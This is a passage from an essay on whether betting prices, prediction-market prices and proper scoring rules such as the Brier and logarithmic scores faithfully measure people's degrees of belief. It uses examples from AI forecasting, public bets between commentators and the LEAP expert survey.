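These examples refute the claim that a credence is a price. They count less against Jeffrey's view, because we can often identify puritans and owners and exclude them from the measurement. An experimenter can also replace the bet with one that nobody has feelings about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson grant most of this. They say such objections show only that bets fail to represent beliefs in particular situations, and they look for a problem that would remain even if every bettor cared only about the money.

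### How a bet can interfere with a belief

Someone who is 90% confident of falling asleep tonight might lie awake worrying if she had money on it. If she thinks betting would cut her chances to 50%, she should pay no more than 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she sleeps. That price is 40 points below her actual confidence, even though she states it sincerely and has no scruples about gambling.

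Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the *interference problem*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On the betting interpretation, a person's credence in a proposition is the price at which she would be willing to buy or sell a bet on it.
2. Whether she should buy depends on how likely the proposition would be if she made the bet.
3. She can only make the bet if she has the opportunity, so she should also take account of anything the opportunity itself tells her.
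4. Her highest buying price therefore reflects her credence that the proposition would be true if she bet on it, given that she has the chance to bet.
5. This equals her present credence in the proposition if the opportunity carries no information about it and the bet has no expected effect on it. Those conditions do not always hold.
6. So a credence and a betting price are different things.

If A is the proposition, the highest price for a $1 ticket is P(if I bet on A, A would be true | I have the opportunity to bet on A), where the vertical bar means "given that". The credence we wanted is P(A). *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), the fuller version of the argument, allows that the two can be equal but holds that a rational bettor always relies on the longer expression.

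The sleeper's problem comes from what the bet causes, but an offer to bet can also be evidence. If a stranger at a conference offers to sell the economist a ticket on a milestone for 30 cents, and she had thought it worth 60, she should wonder what the stranger knows. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb have replied that this is harmless, because her price will match the credence she has after hearing the offer. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that a researcher who offers bets to find out what people believe wants the credence they had before the offer.

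An offer to bet can also change the price you will accept without changing your credence. In one of their examples, a bookmaker asks you to agree to a bet before telling you which side you will have to take. You learn nothing about the event, but you suspect that the bookmaker has, so you refuse a price that matches your credence. This is awkward for de Finetti's procedure, in which the other party chooses the side. Suppose the economist's credence is 60% and the other party already knows the answer. If she names 60 cents, they will buy from her when the milestone is going to arrive, which costs her 40 cents, and sell to her when it isn't, which costs her 60. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 cents. If she names $1 instead, she loses nothing when the milestone arrives and $1 when it doesn't. Her expected loss is then 40 cents, the lowest she can achieve against a fully informed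 opponent, so she does best by claiming to be certain that the milestone will arrive.

Some of the examples depend on a dispute in decision theory. If you are fairly sure you are not a gambler and someone offers you a bet on it, accepting would be evidence that you are one, although a single bet wouldn't make you one. Under *evidential decision theory*, you should take this evidence into account when choosing. Under *causal decision theory*, you should consider only what your choice would cause, so your price can still match your belief. In the examples of the sleeper and the knowing stranger, your price can fail to match your belief under either theory.

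Defenders of betting prices can say that a credence is a disposition that the offer of a bet disrupts, just as a wire can be disposed to conduct electricity even if a circuit-breaker cuts the current whenever a conductor touches it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive for rare cases, but doubt that it makes sense to call something a disposition if testing for it regularly disturbs it. Another proposal is to ask what your double in a different world would bet about this one, since bets made there could have no effects here. But the double could still learn something from being offered a bet. We would also be choosing the imaginary circumstances to make the price equal the credence, which requires us to understand credences already.

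They also think interference is a bigger problem for Jeffrey than the thermometer comparison suggests, because an offer could in principle carry information about any proposition, so no range of propositions is safe. This seems too pessimistic about measurement in practice. An experimenter who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather, and says so, can offer bets on rain without revealing anything about whether it will rain. Bets may therefore have a reliable range, which would depend on who is offering, who is betting and what they can influence, as well as on the subject of the bet.

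### Employees who know the answer or decide it

Someone who works at an AI company may be able to bring a milestone forward. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving this year, but would work weekends if she had money on it, which would raise the chance to 70%. She can rationally pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone arrives this year. A tiny stake wouldn't tempt her to work weekends, but it would also give her little reason to think carefully about the price.

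A fair price may not exist for someone who controls the outcome. Suppose a manager can release a model in December or January, and considers waiting until January to be worth $500. At 60 cents on the dollar, a bet that pays $1,000 if the release is in December costs $600 and would bring a profit of $400, so she declines. At the same price, a bet that pays $10,000 would bring a profit of $4,000, so she buys it and releases in December. She would also sell the larger bet at 60 cents, keep the $6,000 and release in January. She would take either side of it at any price from 10 to 90 cents, so we can't infer from any particular price what she expected to do.

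The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi accept the consequence that people have no probabilities for actions they are currently deciding on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the same reasoning applies to everything a person might do in the future, and people surely have degrees of belief about their future actions. The manager may well have thought in June that a December release was 80% likely. She could have said so in a survey, but a large enough bet would have changed the plan.

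Many AI markets depend on decisions of this kind. Polymarket, one of the largest *prediction markets*, lets people trade tickets on future events, and in November 2025 it had separate markets for possible release days of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. According to the rules reproduced on the tracking site Struct, a release counted only if Google announced the model and opened it to the public. A few people inside Google could therefore decide the outcome, and more would have known the plan.

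Some employees of AI companies appear to trade on such knowledge. Early in 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". It did not name the employee or the trades. The Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* also reports 77 suspected insider positions, in 60 accounts, around OpenAI events such as product releases. Outsiders can also make well-timed bets by luck, so the timing alone doesn't prove insider trading.

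The largest case so far involves an AI company, but the bets were on search trends rather than an AI milestone. In May 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against a Google software engineer, alleging that the engineer used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million in profit on Polymarket. The indictment alleges that the engineer, unlike the people on the other side of the trades, "knew the outcome of these wagers" (quoted in OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). The engineer's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges in September (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

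An insider's ticket purchase probably reflects a sincere and well-founded belief. Insiders distort the measurement mainly by deterring outsiders from trading. An outsider who puts the probability at 60% may decline a ticket offered at 50 cents because the seller could have seen the release schedule, so her refusal is weak evidence of her credence.

Banning insiders reduces this worry but also keeps the people who know most out of the market. Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses about their rules and found few explicit ones (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception. It had clearly banned bets based on confidential information before it fired the employee. An employee who obeys such a rule, like the puritan, has a definite belief but makes no bets that would reveal it.

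### What one accepted bet reveals

Even where every premise holds, people usually accept or refuse an offer rather than name a fair price. Someone who buys a $1 ticket for 20 cents shows only that her credence is at least 20%; it could be 21% or 99%. The seller shows only that his credence is at most 20%. To find each person's fair price, we would have to vary the offer until that person was equally willing to buy or sell.

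Two public bets between well-known commentators on AI show how little a single bet can reveal. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the terms. Christiano gave AI a probability of under 8% of reaching that standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it over 16%. Yudkowsky's figure was for technical ability, whether or not anyone released the system publicly beforehand.

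Yudkowsky and Christiano published probabilities but no price for a ticket. Had Yudkowsky bought a ticket from Christiano for 12 cents that paid $1 if the event happened, both would have expected to gain at least 4 cents. That trade alone would have shown only that Yudkowsky's probability was at least 12% and Christiano's at most 12%. It would have looked the same if Yudkowsky had been nearly certain and Christiano had thought 11%. The stated probabilities therefore gave the public much more information than the bet would have, provided they were sincere.

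In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental system had scored 35 out of 42 points at that year's Olympiad, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rules. Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by then.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. A panel of judges will decide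 the outcome.

Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000. If a dollar counts the same on either side, the bet breaks even at 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%, so Brundage's credence that AI will do eight of the tasks should be at least that high. Marcus's should be at most 91%, so someone who thought AI would probably succeed could also have taken his side.

The high bound on Brundage's credence assumes that only money mattered, but both men were also making a public argument. Suppose the chance to show confidence in AI progress was worth $5,000 to Brundage, win or lose. His break-even credence then falls to 15,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 68%. But the winner only gets to direct the loser's donation, and if Brundage values a dollar of that donation less than a dollar of his own, the bound rises again. We can't tell from the stakes alone which adjustment is larger.

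### What a market price measures

A market's price moves until buying and selling balance, which seems to solve the problem of one-sided bets. But traders with quite different beliefs can produce the same price. If a ticket on a milestone trades at 60 cents, people commonly say that "the market" gives it a 60% chance, though a market has no beliefs.

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski worked out how different a market price and the traders' average belief could be. In his model, traders care only about expected profit, and each has the same amount to spend whatever they believe. Suppose a "yes" ticket costs 60 cents and a "no" ticket costs 40 cents. Anyone who thinks the event more than 60% likely spends it all on "yes" tickets, and everyone else spends it all on "no" tickets. Each "yes" ticket needs a matching "no" ticket, so 60% of the money must be on "yes". Since everyone spends the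 same amount, 60% of the traders must have credences above 60%.

We can't infer more than that from the price. If those 60% of traders are only just above 60% and the others are certain that the event won't happen, the average credence is about 0.6 × 60%, or 36%. If the 60% are certain that it will happen and the others are just below 60%, the average is about 84%. In general, with a price of p, the average credence can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

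The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year that real people don't stake everything they have on a slight edge. In their main model, traders become more cautious as they risk a larger share of their wealth (technically, their utility is the logarithm of wealth). The number of tickets a trader buys is then

tickets = wealth × (credence − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

with a negative answer meaning that the trader sells. At a price of 60 cents, a trader with $1,000 and a credence of 62% buys about 83 tickets, for $50. With a credence of 90%, the same trader buys 1,250 tickets, for $750. In Manski's model both would have spent the full $1,000. When stronger disagreement leads to larger trades, buying and selling balance only if the price equals the average credence, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, this is the ordinary average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz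 also tried other assumptions about caution and found that the price usually stayed close to the average.

Their model seems more realistic than Manski's, and under it the price in a large market is a reasonable estimate of traders' average belief. In a small market, one rich trader can move the price a great deal. Suppose ten traders have $200 each and a credence of 30%, and an eleventh has $2,000 and a credence of 90%. Half the wealth is behind each view, so the price is 60 cents, which is not close to any trader's credence.

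AI markets can be small enough for this to be a practical concern. Struct lists 448 traders and $497,000 of trading for the market on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on 17 November 2025. For the 28 November market, it lists 319 traders and $61,000 of trading, or about $190 per trader. These totals overstate how much money traders have at stake, because they count the same contract each time it is traded.

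Orrery's *Gemini 3.2 released by May 8, 2026?* shows no recent trades for that question and attributes this to thin trading or a lull between events. Any price from an earlier trade may reflect what someone believed before the latest news. The same page lists a contract on Anthropic having the best AI model at the end of May 2026 at 81 cents, up 10 cents, with about $78,000 of trading. In Manski's model, a price of 81 cents is consistent with traders assigning an average probability of anywhere from about 66% to 96%. If Wolfers and Zitzewitz are right, the average is probably near 81%, as long as wealthier traders don't tend to give higher or lower probabilities than others.

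A market price is an average over whoever chose to trade, and Polymarket's traders are mostly anonymous accounts, which may be run by machine-learning researchers, amateurs or automated programs. A researcher who thinks a price of 81 cents is about right has little reason to trade, and one who sees a 30% chance of some milestone in 2040 may not want to lock up money for that long. Someone who wants to know what AI experts believe would have to identify the experts' accounts and infer each expert's views from their trades.

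## How proper scoring rules reward honest reports

In de Finetti's betting procedure, a person naming a price may shade it to suit what the opponent, who will choose the side, seems to believe. De Finetti proposed a second procedure to avoid this, according to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. The forecaster states a probability and, once the outcome is known, receives a penalty equal to the squared error. Nobody picks a side, so the economist who would name $1 to a fully informed opponent no longer has that reason to exaggerate. Forecasters call this penalty the *Brier score*, after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950.

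### Why the simplest score rewards exaggeration

A rule that awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened isn't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, written for users of a large forecasting website, explains this, though it notes that the rule looks like a good one. Someone who says 80% would get 0.8 points if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Suppose the economist believes a milestone has a 60% chance. If she reports 60%, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.6 points, because she gets a full point with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise.

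For a credence p and a report q, the general formula is

expected score = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

This is a straight line in q, so an expert who is more than 50% confident does best by reporting 100%, and one who is less than 50% confident does best by reporting 0%. An expert who is 51% confident and one who is 99% confident would give the same answer.

Penalizing the plain distance between the report and the outcome has the same flaw. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives an example with absurd results. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third is off by two thirds on the colour drawn and by one third on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person who gives every colour a probability of zero is off by a total of only 1, whichever ball is drawn.

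### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Squaring the error fixes the problem. The forecaster pays (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on her credence, so her report can't change it. The second term is zero when she reports her credence and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore *strictly proper*, meaning that an honest report gives a better expected score than any other. If the engineer's credence is 40%, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 40% and 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 for reporting 90%.

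The other well-known proper rule is the *logarithmic score*, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. These scores are negative or zero, and higher is better.

expected score = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

As q rises, the expected score changes at a rate of p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This rate is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks at the honest report. Misreporting lowers the expected score by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

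The Brier score penalizes a forecast by at most 1, while the logarithmic score gives minus infinity to someone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, recommends the logarithmic score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

There are infinitely many other proper rules, and each can be described by a curve G(p), the score that an honest forecaster with credence p expects. If we count the Brier penalty as a negative score, G(p) is −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5. A curve with this shape is *convex*, which means that it never drops below any of its tangent lines.

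To find the scores for a report of 90%, draw the tangent to the curve at 0.9 and read off its height at the two ends. It is −0.01 at a probability of 1, which is the score if the event happens, and −0.81 at a probability of 0, which is the score if it doesn't. The same line gives the expected score of anyone who reports 90%, whatever they believe. At the engineer's credence of 0.4, the line is at −0.49 and the curve is at −0.24. The engineer loses the gap of 0.25 by misreporting, and since the curve never drops below a tangent, no misreport can bring a gain. In symbols, with G′ for the slope of the curve,

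score if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

score if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q)

The reverse also holds. Under any scoring rule, the expected score for a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's credence. If the rule is proper, an honest report always earns the highest expected score, so the honest forecaster's expected score follows the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this result to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which covered forecasts with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

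The picture also helps explain what was wrong with the linear score. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (Pruss, 2026) shows that a researcher can choose almost any reward for the case where the event happens, provided it never falls as the report rises, and then find a reward for the other case that makes the pair proper. The linear score can therefore keep paying q when the event happens, but when it doesn't, the payment must be q + ln(1 − q), plus any constant, instead of 1 − q. With that constant set to zero, the expected payment is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which peaks at q = p.

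### A score as a bundle of small bets

A researcher has 100 tickets that each pay $1 if a milestone arrives, priced at 0.5 cents, 1.5 cents and so on up to 99.5 cents. An economist states a probability that the milestone will arrive, and the researcher sells her every ticket priced below that percentage of $1. If she says 60%, she buys the 60 tickets priced below 60 cents, for a total of $18. She gains $42 if the milestone arrives and loses $18 if it doesn't.

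A Brier penalty of $50 times the squared error would cost her $8 if the milestone arrives and $18 if it doesn't. The tickets therefore amount to this penalty plus a $50 bonus if the milestone arrives. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so it gives her no reason to misstate her belief, as long as each dollar is worth the same to her. If she believes 60% but says 70%, she buys ten more tickets, at prices from 60.5 to 69.5 cents, that she thinks are worth 60 cents each, so she expects to lose 50 cents on them. If she says 50%, she misses ten tickets that she thinks are underpriced and gives up an expected gain of 50 cents.

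Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that every proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions, is a bundle of this kind. The rules differ only in how much weight they put on each price. If m(t) is the weight on tickets with price t, then

penalty if the event happens = the integral from q to 1 of (1 − t) m(t) dt

penalty if it does not = the integral from 0 to q of t m(t) dt

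The first line adds up the profits she missed on tickets she declined, and the second adds up what she spent on tickets that turned out worthless. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. A weight of 1 ÷ (t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic score. If all the weight is on one price, say 40 cents, the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above 40% leads to the same purchase. Someone who believes the probability is 60% would lose nothing by reporting 90%.

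*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof and a formula for how much worse a misreport is expected to score than an honest report. For each price t between the credence and the report, we multiply the distance from t to the credence by m(t), then add up the results. The total equals the gap between the curve and its tangent, because m(t) measures how sharply the curve bends at t.

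This solves one problem with ordinary bets, where a single accepted offer reveals only an upper or lower limit on someone's credence. By stating one number, the economist takes or leaves a ticket at every price. But scoring rules still share most of betting's assumptions about money and motives. Levinstein assumes that the person maximizes expected utility, that her choices and beliefs don't affect the event, and that she doesn't value having a particular belief for its own sake. The manager who can release a model in December or January violates the second assumption. A large enough payment would give the manager a reason to report 100% or 0% and then make the report come true for a perfect score, whatever the plan was in June. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that a rule is proper for someone who dislikes risk only if it is still proper after we convert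 the payments into utility. An employee who would pay an extra 15 cents for each ticket on her company's success will also overstate her credence by 15 points when a researcher sells her tickets through a scoring rule.

### How LEAP scores ranges and best guesses

LEAP uses three scoring rules, one for each kind of answer it asks for.

| What the expert gives | Scoring rule | Answer with the best expected score |
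|---|---|---|
| Probability of an event | Brier score | Her credence |
| Values with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of exceeding the outcome | Quantile score | Those three points of her own distribution |
| A single estimate of a quantity | Squared error | The average of the values she thinks possible, weighted by probability |

The *quantile score* penalizes misses unequally. Suppose an expert is asked for a value x that she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. Her penalty is 0.25 times the distance if the outcome is higher than x, and 0.75 times the distance if it is lower. Let F be the chance she gives to the outcome being below x. Raising x slightly changes her expected penalty at a rate of 0.75F − 0.25(1 − F), which equals F − 0.25. This rate is negative when F is below 25% and positive when F is above it, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports her true 25% point.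 For the 75% point the two weights swap places, and for the median they are equal.

The median answers to LEAP's question about the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. If an expert gave those values and the true figure were 30%, her penalties would be 0.25 × 21 = 5.25, 0.5 × 12 = 6 and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

The score rewards honesty only about those three points. Two experts could both honestly answer 9%, 18% and 28% even if one thinks a share above 60% is almost impossible and the other gives it a one in five chance. Murphy and colleagues estimate the rest of each expert's forecast by fitting a standard curve to the three answers, and they acknowledge that the results may be less reliable at the extremes. That calls for caution when using the curves to judge how likely experts think very fast progress is.

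Squared error can also surprise an expert who doesn't know that it rewards reporting the average of her probability distribution rather than the most likely value. LEAP asked for single estimates of the percentage of panelists who will agree, at the end of 2030, that AI systems have some serious limitation, such as shallow reasoning. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that 10% of them will agree and a 20% chance that 60% will. Her best answer is the average, 20%, even though she is sure it won't be the true figure. Her expected squared error is 400 if she says 20% and 500 if she says 10%, the most likely value. If she sincerely reports 10%, a reader who takes it for her average will misread her.

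Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of *skill scores*, which weather forecasters use to compare a forecast's performance with a reference forecast's. These are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. In LEAP, the institute also normalizes scores before awarding prizes, to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Murphy and colleagues leave the full method to a later update, but mention recentring by a mean and scaling by a standard deviation.

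This could matter a lot if the standard deviation comes from the panel's scores after the outcome is known. Suppose the experts' reports on a milestone centre on 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their Brier penalties will vary nearly four times as much if the milestone arrives as if it doesn't. Dividing by that variation shrinks the penalties if it arrives relative to those if it doesn't, so an expert who believes the chance is 20% would get her best expected score by reporting about 6%. The institute could avoid this by dividing by a figure that it fixes in advance.

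### What a misreport costs

Suppose a researcher pays an expert $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If she reports a probability ten percentage points away from what she believes, she lowers her expected payment by 0.1² × $100, or $1. Another researcher might instead use the logarithmic score, at $100 per nat (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Credence | Report | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
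|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 60% | 70% | $1.00 | $2.26 |
| 40% | 90% | $25.00 | $75.07 |
| 1% | 0.1% | Under 1 cent | $1.41 |

Under a $100 Brier payment, an expert who believes 60% but reports 70% loses $1 in expectation. At LEAP's flat rate of pay, $1 is worth about 16 seconds of the median expert's time. If she needed longer than that to work out which figure she believed, the payment wouldn't make it worth the trouble. Overstating a credence by 50 points would cost the engineer $25 in expectation, which is little if the higher number helps the company raise money.

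The incentive to correct a small misreport is weak because the misreport only leads the expert to accept slightly bad bets or decline slightly good ones. Under any smooth proper rule, halving a small misreport cuts the expected loss to about a quarter, so the expert gains very little by removing the last few points of error. A researcher can raise the stakes or choose a rule that puts more weight on some prices than others, but the incentive will still fade as the report approaches the expert's credence.

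The logarithmic score gives experts a much stronger incentive than the Brier score to report small probabilities honestly. An expert who believes 1% but says 0.1% has understated the chance by a factor of ten, which could matter a great deal if the event is a catastrophe. This costs her an average of 0.009² × $100, or about 0.8 cents, under the Brier score and $1.41 under the logarithmic score. But the logarithmic score also exposes her to much larger losses. If the event happens, she loses $691 for a report of 0.1% and $461 for a report of 1%, while the Brier penalty can never exceed $100. Few experts would agree to risk hundreds of dollars on a survey question, and if an expert reported zero and the event happened, the penalty would be infinite and impossible to collect.

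Proper scores reward research more than fine-tuning an answer. Suppose an expert whose forecast is 50% could read some papers that she expects to move her to 10% or 90%, with equal probability. Reading them would cut her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.09, which is worth $16 at the same stakes. Mayland did this kind of research by reading the Clay institute's rules.

### Beliefs without a precise number

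All these derivations assume that the forecaster has a credence p, and show that she should report it if she wants only to maximize her expected score. Suppose the economist's beliefs only support a range from 45% to 70%. Reporting 45% maximizes her expected Brier score if we calculate it from one end of the range, and reporting 70% does if we calculate it from the other, but the rule gives her no way to choose between them. If she reports 57.5%, her expected loss compared with reporting any credence in the range, calculated from that credence, is at most 0.125² × $100, or $1.56. The institute can score her answer precisely even though her belief is imprecise.

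De Finetti showed that if a person's probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability, some coherent set of probabilities *dominates* them by getting a lower total Brier penalty whatever happens. Suppose an economist gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of not arriving. Her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if it arrives and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it doesn't. If she lowers each number by five points, to 55% and 45%, her penalties fall to 0.405 and 0.605. No other forecast dominates a coherent one.

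The people exposed to these certain losses are the same people who can lose to a Dutch book. Schervish and colleagues extend this equivalence from the Brier score to other strictly proper rules under mild conditions. If the rule is also continuous (has no sudden jumps), then for every finite set of incoherent forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. If the rule is discontinuous, there may be no single coherent set that always scores better.

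This gives the economist a reason to revise her numbers, but it doesn't tell us what she believed. She might have been confident about the 60% and careless about the 50%, in which case 60% and 40% would describe her beliefs better than 55% and 45%. Under the Brier score, any probability of the milestone arriving between about 54.7% and 55.2%, with the remainder on it not arriving, scores better than her original pair whether or not the milestone arrives. Levinstein points out that which forecasts dominate can also depend on the scoring rule, so the theorem doesn't single out one correction as right.

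Coherent answers don't have to be honest either. The engineer's 90% and 10% avoid dominance just as they avoid a Dutch book. A single probability between 0 and 100% is always coherent, so most of the evidence would have to come from questions with several linked answers. On LEAP's questions about ranges, the survey form is designed to reject values in the wrong order, and Murphy and colleagues discard any that it misses, so the remaining values are in the right order partly because the form required it.

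## Risk attitudes, prizes and what incentives do in experiments

A proper scoring rule that pays in money rewards honesty only if forecasters value every extra dollar equally. Most people would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100, which economists call *risk aversion*. Suppose a researcher pays an economist $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, and she gives a milestone an 80% chance. If she reports 80%, she gets $96 if it arrives and $36 if it doesn't. If she reports 74%, she gets about $93 or $45. The lower report costs her 36 cents on average but makes the payment more predictable, so she may prefer it.

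Economists represent this caution with a utility curve that flattens as the payment grows. With a square-root curve, for example, $100 is worth only twice as much as $25. If the payment is 1 − (1 − q)² when the event happens and 1 − q² when it doesn't, someone with credence p and square-root utility chooses the report q that maximizes

p√(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)√(1 − q²)

Setting the rate of change to zero gives

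q ÷ (1 − q) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × √[(1 − q²) ÷ (1 − (1 − q)²)]

The left side is the odds she reports, and the first bracket on the right is the odds she believes. The square root is below 1 whenever she reports more than 50%, so her reported odds are too low. If she believes 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, she reports odds of about 2.8 to 1, or 74%. She would report 58% if she believed 60%, and 83% if she believed 90%. If she believed 1%, she would report 3.6%, which would be a large exaggeration if the event were a catastrophe.

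This calculation treats the $100 as all the money she has. If she also counts $10,000 in savings, the curve is almost straight over the range of possible payments, and she reports about 79.95%. So risk aversion should have little effect on what well-paid experts report unless they think about the payment separately from the rest of their wealth, as people in experiments often seem to do.

Many people also act as though high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher, which psychologists call *probability weighting*. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that adjusting the payments for a forecaster's utility curve doesn't fix this, so a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely but acts as if it were 80% likely will still report 80%.

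A report of 50% is especially tempting because it pays $75 whatever happens. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) tested how 93 people responded to a Brier-type payment when the probabilities were known. The participants reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, when they should have done so in 5%.

### Paying in chances of a prize

One remedy is to fix the size of the prize and let accuracy affect only the chance of winning it. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, develop a general version of this idea, which earlier economists had used in more limited settings. With a $100 prize, it works like this:

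1. The economist reports 80%.
2. The milestone arrives, for a Brier penalty of 0.04, or it doesn't, for a penalty of 0.64.
3. The researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The economist wins $100 if the number is larger than her penalty, and nothing otherwise.

Her chance of winning is 96% if the milestone arrives and 36% if it doesn't, which makes 84% overall by her own estimate. Reporting 74% would lower the overall chance to 83.64%. Only two payments are possible, so the shape of her utility curve between them makes no difference as long as she prefers $100 to nothing.

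The rule still assumes that she has no other stake in the milestone and that she combines the probabilities correctly. If she works out her overall chance of winning and then distorts it, reporting honestly is still her best choice, because a larger chance still looks larger to her. But if she distorts the 80% before working out that chance, her report will be biased again.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people reported known probabilities more accurately under this rule than under an ordinary Brier-type payment. Evidence conflicts on whether rewarding people with chances to win a prize makes them ignore risk. Hossain and Okui acknowledge a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink in which lottery rewards did much worse than money at this. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found that such rewards did work when people were asked to state a probability.

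### Matching the milestone against a lottery

The economist Edi Karni published another remedy in 2009. It resembles the lottery with 100 tickets, except that the comparisons decide what the expert receives. The expert reports a probability, and the researcher draws a percentage at random. If the draw is below her report, she gets a ticket that pays $100 if the milestone arrives. If it is above her report, she gets a lottery ticket whose chance of paying $100 equals the draw.

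Suppose she believes 80% but reports 90%. This changes what she gets only if the draw falls between 80 and 90. She then has to rely on the milestone, which she thinks is 80% likely, when she could have had a lottery with a better chance. If she reports 70%, a draw between 70 and 80 leaves her with a lottery that is worse than relying on the milestone. For a credence p and a report q, her overall chance of winning is

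pq + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2

A ten-point misreport therefore costs her half a percentage point in her chance of winning, compared with a full point under the binarized rule.

Utility curves don't matter here either, because there is again only one prize. But the expert has to value the prize equally whether she wins it through the milestone or the lottery. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, describe people who like betting on their own success and dislike betting on their own failure. A developer with that preference would overstate the chance that their own lab reaches a milestone. The lottery and the milestone ticket also have to pay at the same time. If the lottery pays this week and the ticket pays in 2040, an impatient expert will report a low number to improve her chance of getting the lottery.

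### Correcting the answers afterwards

Offerman and colleagues adjust each person's answers afterwards instead of changing the scoring rule. Two of them, Sonnemans and Offerman, tested an early form of the method in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (2001). They gave 21 participants nine sheets each. Every sheet listed the same 21 pairs of payments, each pair showing what a person would earn under a Brier-type rule for one possible report (0%, 5%, 10% and so on). The roll of a ten-sided die determined which payment in the pair a participant received.

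On the sheet where the die gave an 80% chance, someone who cared only about the average payment would choose the pair for a report of 80%. A cautious participant might choose the pair for 70%. If that participant later reports 70% on a question without known odds, the researcher reads it as a belief of 80%. The nine sheets give nine such points, and joining them produces a curve that translates any report into a belief. The curve corrects for risk aversion and probability weighting together, so the researcher doesn't need to know which one caused the distortion.

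Sonnemans and Offerman excluded three people whose curves sloped downwards in places. For the others, 79% of the corrected answers were within five points of the original reports, and the average fell only from 60.8% to 60.3%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that risk attitudes need not distort reports much.

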